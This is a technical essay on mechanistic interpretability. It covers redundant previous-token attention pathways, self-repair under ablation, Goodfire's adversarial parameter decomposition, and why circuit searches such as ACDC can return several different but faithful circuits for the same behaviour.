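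In the other mechanism, neurons in the feed-forward layers normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network has only stopped cancelling the head's contribution, though this can look as if something has replaced 0.7 of it. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensate vary from text to text. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

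Normalisation also affects attention patterns, since standard layers normalise the residual stream before attention too. Suppose removing an early head's output makes the vectors that a later head reads 5% shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, so the query and the key both grow, and every surviving position-to-position term in the later head grows by about 11%. A pathway that adds 4 to the score would then add 4.4, and the previous token's weight would rise from 0.53 to 0.63. Keeping the divisor at its original value avoids this distortion.

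Some repair may still come from real substitutes. Rushing and Nanda discuss the speculative iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in the prediction carried by the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, if an early head fails to do a task, the information that calls for the task remains in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can act on it. The later head would be a pathway that contributes nothing until the network is damaged.

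### Freezing later components

To find out whether a substitute pathway was already active before pathway A was removed, an experimenter can freeze later components at their intact outputs. The experimenter records the output of every component between A and the head under study, then removes A and replaces those components' outputs with the recordings. The head then computes its attention pattern from a residual stream that lacks A's output but is otherwise unchanged, because the components in between could not change in response to the removal.

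Comparing this with an ordinary ablation, in which later components can react, gives four possible outcomes:

| A removed, later components free | A removed, later components frozen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern survives | Pattern survives | Another pathway was already active |
| Pattern survives | Pattern fails | A later component took over only after the damage |
| Pattern fails | Pattern survives | Later components had already passed on A's signal |
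| Pattern fails | Pattern fails | No other pathway is strong enough |

The frozen run alone can be misleading, as the third row shows. If A feeds B and B feeds the head, the recording of B still contains what A supplied, so a simple chain can look like two independent pathways.

Freezing and ablation both create combinations of vectors that might never occur on a real text. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically when given such combinations. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another.

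### A test procedure with a constructed example

Suppose a head H in the fifth layer of a model with learned position embeddings attends to the previous token, with 50 tokens visible. H has a position term and a copying term, each of which adds 8 to the previous token's score (all numbers here are invented). The copying term arises because an earlier head E has copied the previous token's embedding to the current position, and H matches the copy with the original. The experimenter knows none of this at the start.

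The experimenter first checks that the pattern is positional. With 50 tokens visible, H puts more than 99% of its weight on the previous token, whether the input is ordinary text or random tokens. So the pattern as a whole does not need common word pairs. H might still have a term that matches such pairs, because when the weight is this close to one, losing the few points of score it adds would make no visible difference.

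Splitting the score into terms avoids the saturation. The experimenter calculates how much more each term adds to the previous token's score than to the other visible tokens' scores, and finds the two contributions of 8. This step only identifies candidate pathways, because a large term may be unnecessary and a term that looks like a single pathway may combine several.

Deleting either term from the score leaves an attention weight of 0.984. Deleting both leaves 0.02, the weight that 50 equal scores would give, so no third term can produce the pattern alone.

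Self-repair becomes possible if the experimenter removes head E instead of the copying term. If the weight stays at 0.984 when both E and the position term are removed, something else must be supplying the copy. If freezing the heads between E and H then lowers the weight to 0.02, the replacement was inactive in the intact network. The model would have two normally active pathways and a third that becomes active only after damage.

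Testing each pathway alone is stricter than removing one at a time, because a real head has many small terms besides the main ones. Suppose a pathway adds only 4 to the attention score, and the small terms together add another 4. With the other main pathway removed, the attention weight is 0.984 and the pathway seems sufficient. Removing the small terms too lowers the weight to 0.527.

The choice of replacement matters when the experimenter ablates E's output:

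- Zero removes the copy, but it also shortens the residual stream, so normalisation can make the position term look stronger than it is.
- E's average output over many texts and positions removes the copy and changes the vector's length less. It does not favour any particular token much.
- E's output on another text may contain a copy of a different token. If that token also occurs once in the current text, the copying term gives it a score of 8, the same as the position term gives the previous token, and each gets 0.496 of the weight. The position term then seems too weak, when in fact the replacement has created a competitor for it.

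The position vector at position 30 is the same in every text, so replacing it with its average over texts at that position changes nothing. The same is true of the output of a head that copies position vectors. Unless the experimenter also averages over positions, or takes the replacement from a different position, a necessary pathway will appear to have no effect.

The last step is to use inputs on which the pathways disagree. H's copying term matches tokens by identity, so it should fail to single out the previous token if the same token also occurs earlier in the text:

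| Terms left in H | Previous token occurs once | Previous token also occurs earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Both | above 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Position term only | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Copying term only | 0.984 | 0.496 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two terms are redundant only on text without repetition. On text with repetition, only the position term is enough by itself. This difference barely shows in the intact head, so the experimenter has to run the ablations on text with repetition.

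Putting the two pathways in conflict can also show which is stronger. The experimenter swaps the position vectors of the previous token and another token just before H computes its keys. The position term now raises the other token's score, while the copying term still raises the previous token's. If each term adds 8, each token gets about half of the weight. If the copying term added only 6, the other token would get 87% and the previous token 12%. The split depends on the difference between the two contributions, which softmax does not hide as it hides their sum.

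### Goodfire's parameter decomposition

This procedure only works for pathways that someone has thought to look for. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method that automatically searches for a network's working parts. The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes the method, and the paper version (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

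VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each rank-one part reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so parts can represent computations in superposition. A part of a query or key matrix can also span several heads, because the method treats all the heads in a layer as one matrix.

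A second network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, between 0 and 1. The idea is that an unimportant part can be weakened or removed, in any combination with other unimportant parts, without changing the model's output. VPD tests this by multiplying each part by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training draws some values of $r_c$ at random and uses an optimiser to choose others adversarially, so that the resulting masks change the output as much as possible. The parts and importance values are trained to keep the output close to the original under these masks. A penalty on $|g_c|^p$ keeps the importance values low, and another penalty applies to parts that are important on very many tokens.

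Goodfire applied the method to a language model with four layers, six heads per layer, 67 million parameters and rotary position encoding. Of 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were in use, and on average 205 were important at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues report training the model with a weight decay of 0.1, so it doesn't test what training does without a weight penalty.

### Previous-token attention in the decomposed model

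In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most other heads also attend to it to some extent. Braun and colleagues traced this to one query part and one key part, which are important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, respectively. Both parts have their largest weights in the main previous-token head but extend into other heads. Their joint contribution to the attention score is highest for nearby tokens. When Braun and colleagues subtracted this contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

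Two parts that are active on nearly every token, together with RoPE, fit the nearly constant queries and keys that Cheng and colleagues found in larger models. The collapse is also evidence against a backup within each head's score, because the remaining terms did not preserve the pattern. It doesn't show whether one head can replace another, because subtracting the pair's contribution affected all the heads at once.

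To test whether the heads also copy the same information, Braun and colleagues compared the heads' value and output matrices. The overlap between different heads was close to that of random directions, both for the directions they read from (about the same or slightly lower) and for the directions they wrote to (about the same or slightly higher). They tentatively conclude that the heads mostly carry different information from the previous token, possibly because this lets the layer read more than one head could. This is some of the best evidence so far that heads with matching attention patterns need not be duplicates, but it comes from comparing weights, not from removing the heads separately and together.

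Single and joint ablations were compared in another case. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angled bracket with probability 0.547. Removing one feed-forward part lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Each removal alone greatly reduces the probability, so these two parts are not redundant.

The same example shows how much an ablation's effect depends on the state of the other parts. When Braun and colleagues removed the second layer's important attention outputs from the full model at the last token, the bracket's probability fell to 0.015. When they repeated the removal with every other part scaled by its importance value, so that unimportant parts were absent, the probability stayed near 1. The attention outputs no longer seemed necessary because removing the unimportant parts also removed whatever competed with the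 right answer. With adversarial masks on the unimportant parts, the probability fell to 0.021.

### Could VPD name one redundant pathway and ignore the other?

Suppose A and B are the two redundant pathways from the start of this section, each adding 8 to the score. For simplicity, suppose each depends on one rank-one part and contributes in proportion to that part's mask. VPD has to assign an importance to A and to B, and the masks can then take any values those importances allow.

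| Importance of A and B | Worst permitted case | Weight on previous token | Penalty, $p = 2$ | Penalty, $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both intact | above 0.9999 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | A intact, B removed | 0.984 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Both at half strength | 0.984 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 0 and 0 | Both removed | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Marking either A or B as important is enough to pass the adversarial test, even if the other is marked unimportant, because no permitted mask can touch the one marked important, and that one is sufficient on its own. The test fails only when both are marked unimportant, since the optimiser can then remove them together.

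By the end of training, the penalty favours identifying only one pathway. Bushnaq and colleagues lower $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4. Two half-important parts receive a smaller penalty than one fully important part until $p$ reaches 1, after 62.5% of the training steps. From then on, the single part receives the smaller penalty.

The penalty on frequently important parts complicates this, because it grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a part is important. If A and B are redundant on every token, marking A as important on half of the tokens and B on the other half gives a lower penalty than always marking A. With Goodfire's batches of 64 texts of 512 tokens each, and with this penalty at half the weight of the main one, the two penalties together fall from about 8.5 to 8.0 per token. Two pathways that can do the same job on every token could therefore appear to be specialised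 for different tokens. Training might not find such a division, because the network that estimates importance would have to learn an arbitrary rule for it.

The decomposition could also merge the two pathways. If A and B write in the same direction, their sum may be a rank-one matrix, which VPD can represent as one part. Similarly, a single query part can produce the previous-token pattern in several heads, so the list of parts would not show that one of those heads was enough.

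The definitions in the papers are stricter than the training objective. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which introduced VPD's predecessor, defines a part as causally important if and only if the model requires it to compute its output. Braun and colleagues likewise say that removing a part with an importance of 1 should change the output. Neither A nor B is important by this definition, because the model can do without either one alone. But it should also be possible to remove all unimportant parts together, and removing both A and B destroys the pattern. No assignment of 0 and 1 to a redundant pair meets both requirements. Training still produces an assignment because it never removes a part with an importance of 1, and so never tests whether the model needs that part.

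The main text discusses the opposite case, in which two parts cancel each other, so removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not. VPD correctly labels both important. The adversarial test is designed to catch parts wrongly labelled unimportant, the more serious error if the aim is a sufficient explanation. For example, on the prompt "The princess lost her crown", a set of six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, but adversarial masks on the remaining parts lowered it to less than 0.0005. The six parts were sufficient only as long as nothing else interfered. But a redundant pathway pushes the attention score in the same direction as the first, so it doesn't interfere, and this test shouldn't be expected to flag it.

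The decomposition only approximately meets even its own criterion. The divergence between the original output and the masked output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition should be considerably more robust than this one, but they do not want complete robustness, because an unrestricted search could combine many tiny, harmless contributions into a large error.

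An experimenter could still use VPD to look for redundancy by adding the missing test, which is to remove each important part from the full model, one at a time, after the decomposition. If the output or the attention pattern hardly changes, the part probably has a substitute. To find it, the experimenter could fix that part's importance at 0 and re-estimate the other importance values without changing the parts themselves. Braun and colleagues already re-estimate importance with fixed parts when they study individual prompts. If a previously unimportant part now gets a high value and the masked output is as accurate as before, that part is a candidate for the second pathway. The original network's weights never change, so the network cannot have learned this pathway in response to losing the first. Removing both parts from the full model would then show whether the pattern depends on having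 at least one of them.

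## Is there one correct circuit when several would suffice?

The smallest faithful circuit includes only one of two redundant pathways. Two searches may therefore return different pathways, and both results will pass the usual test.

Besides faithfulness, researchers commonly judge circuits by completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it contains everything that contributes to the behaviour, which researchers usually check by ablating the circuit and seeing whether the rest of the network fails. It is minimal if removing any part makes it unfaithful.

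Suppose again that 50 tokens are visible and that pathways A and B each add 8 to the previous token's attention score:

| Circuit | Weight with only the circuit | Weight with only the rest | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | above 0.9999 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A | 0.984 | 0.984 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 0.984 | 0.984 | Yes | No | Yes |

No circuit meets all three criteria. One solution is to relax minimality and keep any part whose removal matters once some other part is gone, which would include both A and B. The conflict doesn't arise if neither pathway is enough alone. If each adds only 4, for example, A alone gives a weight of 0.527, so a faithful circuit has to contain both.

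A stricter check of completeness is to remove the same part from the circuit and from the whole network, then compare the results. Removing A from the circuit that contains only A lowers the weight to 0.02, but removing A from the whole head leaves it at 0.984. Anyone who took the small circuit for the full mechanism would wrongly expect the weight to drop sharply in both cases.

### How a search chooses between pathways

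ACDC, an automated search by Conmy and colleagues, starts with all the connections between a model's components. It works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is a drop of 0.05 in the attention weight. If the search tests A first, it removes A because the weight falls only to 0.984. Removing B as well would lower the weight to 0.02, so the search keeps B. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A instead.

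Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested how much the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tries the heads within each layer. This order is arbitrary because those heads run in parallel. The researchers ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, in which the model has to choose between two names, and changed only this order between runs. The circuits had 353 connections on average and chose the right name 91% of the time, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them.

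Searches that use gradients to estimate the effect of a removal may discard both A and B. When both are intact, softmax is saturated, and the gradient predicts that removing either one would lower the weight by only 0.00004. One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between a corrupted input and the original one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) does this in one of its two methods. If neither pathway adds anything on the corrupted input, each then gets credit for 0.49, half of the total effect, and the search keeps both unless its size limit leaves room for only one.

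An exhaustive search avoids these problems but is practical only for tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed all the candidate explanations of small feed-forward networks trained on logical functions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found that one network could have several circuits that made no errors, and that one circuit could have several valid interpretations. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. So the ambiguity can remain even when the search is exhaustive, although these networks had no attention.

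### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each text contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of model and word source, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

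In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on words from another run in the same band, it was on average 99% to 102% as accurate as on words from its own run.

The circuits also had a common core. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as a full circuit. Connections that appeared in only one condition did not work at all on their own, and about 90% of them appeared in only one of the three runs. ACDC seems to find the same main mechanism each time and fill in the rest somewhat arbitrarily.

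Bayat Makou and colleagues support this by testing the connections that belong to a single band. Adding these to the core shared by all conditions improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. But in every model, the improvement on their own band equaled the whole gap between that core and the full circuit. The added set therefore probably contained every connection outside the core, not only those found in one band. If so, the test mainly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

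To check whether the tests could have missed a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an answer from the text after one cue and to recall it from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method can detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

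When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of the 75 circuits, accuracy fell to at most 0.44%. If a circuit had omitted a fully redundant pathway, the rest of the model should have kept working. This suggests that the alternatives are small detours around a necessary core rather than complete duplicates of the mechanism. The evidence is not conclusive, because the removed connections carried values from a text without the repeated words, and those values might have interfered with a surviving pathway.

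### Two circuits with hardly anything in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for alternatives more deliberately. After finding one circuit for the indirect-object task, they searched again with a penalty on every connection already used. They also required each circuit to work with all other connections set to zero, and they call such a circuit a sheaf.

The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both chose the right name every time. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from about 32,500 connections, would share about 46. The sheaves share about twice as many, so some connections may be hard to replace, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

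Removing the first sheaf reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though about 93% of the second sheaf remained. Under the definition of redundancy used so far, the model should have kept working without either sheaf. One possible reason it failed is that both sheaves depend on the 96 connections they share. Another is that the other 30,000 connections interfere with the second sheaf, so it works only when they are switched off. Removing only the 1,062 connections unique to the first sheaf would help distinguish these explanations.

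The search also favours this outcome because its objective rewards sheaves whose removal breaks the behaviour, so it tends to reject any that would leave a working duplicate. The experiment shows that very different parts of GPT-2 can each do the task in isolation, but it doesn't show that the intact model has two redundant mechanisms for it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran 20 searches and found that only 11 connections appeared in every sheaf. Three of these form a chain from the input to the first feed-forward network, then to the value vectors of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The chain alone gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of its connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing one link already breaks a simple chain, so removing a second should do no further damage. At least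 some of these connections must therefore also matter in another way.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues prohibited all three connections, the search no longer found good circuits for the whole task, but it still did when they split the task by the order of the names. They conclude that even this core is not essential. However, splitting the task makes it easier, because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit could succeed by picking a name by position, without detecting which name is repeated.

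A loose measure of success also allows more circuits. Using another search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% under the loose requirement and by 34% under the strict one.

Their theorem about why such alternatives exist rests on strong assumptions. It leaves out normalisation and treats each connection as adding a roughly fixed amount to the logits for a given prompt. The model's top answer must lead by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and pruning must change each logit by less than $\gamma/2$, so that it can't change the answer. Finally, the theorem assumes most of what one would want it to prove, which is that there are two sets of connections with little overlap and nearly the same total effect.

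Chen, Jin and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that two circuits can have nearly the same effect but little overlap, though their experiments are better evidence than this theorem. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable effects, two circuits must have nearly the same effect, and with enough circuits per effect, some pair must also have little overlap. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has $12 \times 13 = 156$ removable connections and so at most $2^{156}$ circuits. But their bound on the number of distinguishable effects is at least $2^D$, where $D$ is the number of logits to match, so the argument fails once $D$ reaches 156, for example with two logits on each of 78 prompts. Two circuits with the same effect could also both be wrong, so their agreement with the full model has to be a separate assumption.

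### Every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons and replaced their values at the last token with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made three small language models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases.

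With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

Replacing either of these subsets overturns the correct answer, so that answer depends on both. The subsets are therefore alternative ways to change the answer, not redundant ways to produce it. The size of the correct answer's initial lead may explain much of the result. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead of less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn and leaves more for a second subset. Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

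### Why two circuits can differ

Two different circuits for one behaviour could mean several things, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One mechanism described twice | Each circuit works on the other's inputs, and their common core does most of the work |
| Different mechanisms for different inputs | At least one circuit fails on the other's inputs |
| Artefact of the ablation | The difference disappears with another kind of replacement |
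| Redundancy | Each circuit works alone, and the model fails only when both are gone |

The Pythia results are consistent with a single mechanism described many times. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) provides better evidence for different mechanisms. On its faithfulness scale, the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated circuit scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition problems scored −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box, and a circuit found on the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A faithful circuit can therefore contain two mechanisms, and this can't be detected from its faithfulness score.

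Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The one-way cases are ambiguous, because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might partly overlap. To address this, they group examples by which connections seem to matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. Such grouping could separate texts with repeated tokens from texts without them, but it would not reveal two pathways that are both active on every text.

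We can't tell from the amount of overlap which explanation is right. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45. The circuits from different bands in the largest Pythia model overlapped less (0.366) but still worked on each other's texts. The comparison is rough because the tasks and search methods differed, but it shows why circuits need to be tested on each other's inputs.

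Li and Subramani found that the search method can affect the resulting circuit more than the task does. On the same task, circuits from their two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Whether neurons appear necessary can also depend on how they are ablated. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, a model's preference for the correct capital city fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

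Bayat Makou and colleagues also suspect an artefact. When they replaced removed connections with values from another text, circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own frequency band. Setting the connections to zero eliminated this advantage, but it also reduced accuracy in the three largest models to near chance, which left little to compare. When they used average values instead, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. The case for an artefact is therefore weaker than they suggest.

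The remaining possibility is that the mechanisms really are redundant. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Small changes in the settings or starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms from the same data, and some learned several in parallel. But parallel algorithms might each do part of the computation, so showing that they are redundant would require ablating them both separately and together.

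### Do these results apply to attention by position?

None of these experiments tests how a head finds the previous token. Yavuz replaced only feed-forward neurons at the last token, and modular addition is a different kind of problem. The indirect-object circuits of Chen, Jin and colleagues may include positional heads, but the researchers didn't examine what makes those heads attend where they do.

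The Pythia experiment comes closest to testing positional attention, because copying a repeated sequence relies on previous-token and induction heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the odds of being in the core shared by all conditions were 4 to 14 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. The searches therefore found these heads more consistently than most others, but this doesn't mean that each head has only one way to find the previous token.

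The experiment could not have detected a second way of attending by position. The original and corrupted texts had the same length and differed only in the words at five positions. Any constant part of a query or key is the same in both texts, so swapping activations between them doesn't change it. Pythia also applies its positional rotations inside each head, so no connection between components represents them. A search for positional pathways would need corrupted inputs that change the positions, and would have to treat the terms of a head's attention score as separate components.

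Rai and colleagues varied position in one experiment, asking Qwen2.5-7B about the first, second or later object in a list of eight. The circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, falling gradually to 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A circuit can evidently depend on the position of the relevant information. This differs from attending at a fixed distance, and the experiment doesn't show which heads or pathways changed.

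### Claims of sufficiency and necessity

The parts of a faithful circuit are enough to reproduce a particular measure on particular inputs under a particular kind of ablation. The model may still use other parts, and another circuit might work just as well.

Even that limited claim depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping the rejected connections raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions from about 12% to about 97%. The selected components were therefore nearly sufficient only with all their outgoing connections, not with the selected ones alone.

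If removing a part breaks a behaviour, nothing else in the model can replace that part under those conditions, but the part may not be specific to that behaviour. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five models. In circuits built from whole heads and feed-forward networks, a median of 78% to 89% of the components that mattered for one example, depending on the method, belonged to the circuit for the whole task. These circuits were therefore consistent across examples, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

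If removing a part changes nothing, one can say only that the model doesn't need it while everything else is intact.

### Editing one pathway

Suppose someone wants to stop a head from attending to the previous token and finds a faithful circuit that contains only pathway A. Even though the circuit is faithful, deleting A doesn't achieve this, because pathway B still works and 98.4% of the attention weight stays where it was.

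Redirecting the attention is no easier. If the edit makes A add its 8 points to the token two back instead of the previous token, the two tokens each get about half of the weight. A would have to add about 12 points to give the new target 98%.

An edit can also damage other tasks and still leave the positional pattern intact. This may happen if it deletes a component of pathway A that is shared by many tasks, as most components in Li and Subramani's circuits are. Before editing, one should therefore remove the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the edit has to cover the remaining pathway too. It would also help to test the edit on inputs where the pathways should disagree, because a pathway that does little on ordinary text may dominate on those inputs.

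### Repeated tokens and longer texts

Training only has to make pathways produce the same results on the training data. A pathway that uses position and one that matches a copied token can still produce different results on unfamiliar text, for example when the previous token also occurs earlier.

A circuit can omit a part that seems negligible on ordinary text but matters when a token repeats. Suppose the copying pathway adds 14 to the previous token's attention score and the positional pathway adds only 2. On ordinary text with 50 visible tokens, the copying pathway alone gives the previous token more than 99.99% of the weight, so the smallest faithful circuit leaves the positional pathway out. If the same token also appears once earlier in the text, the copying pathway alone splits the weight evenly between the two occurrences. The full head still gives the previous token 88% because the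 positional pathway adds 2 to that occurrence's score, so the model mostly avoids a failure that the circuit would predict.

A purely positional explanation of L4H11 would be incomplete, because the head does worse when a token occurs twice in a row. If different starting weights lead to different algorithms, as they did in modular addition, two models that predict ordinary text equally well could rely on different pathways and behave differently on repeated tokens.

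On long texts, a circuit that keeps only one pathway can behave differently from the full model, even when both pathways still point to the right token. If two pathways each add 8 to the previous token's attention score and 8,000 tokens are visible, one pathway alone gives that token only 27% of the attention weight, while both together give it 99.9%. A circuit or an edit tested only on short texts may therefore fail on long ones.
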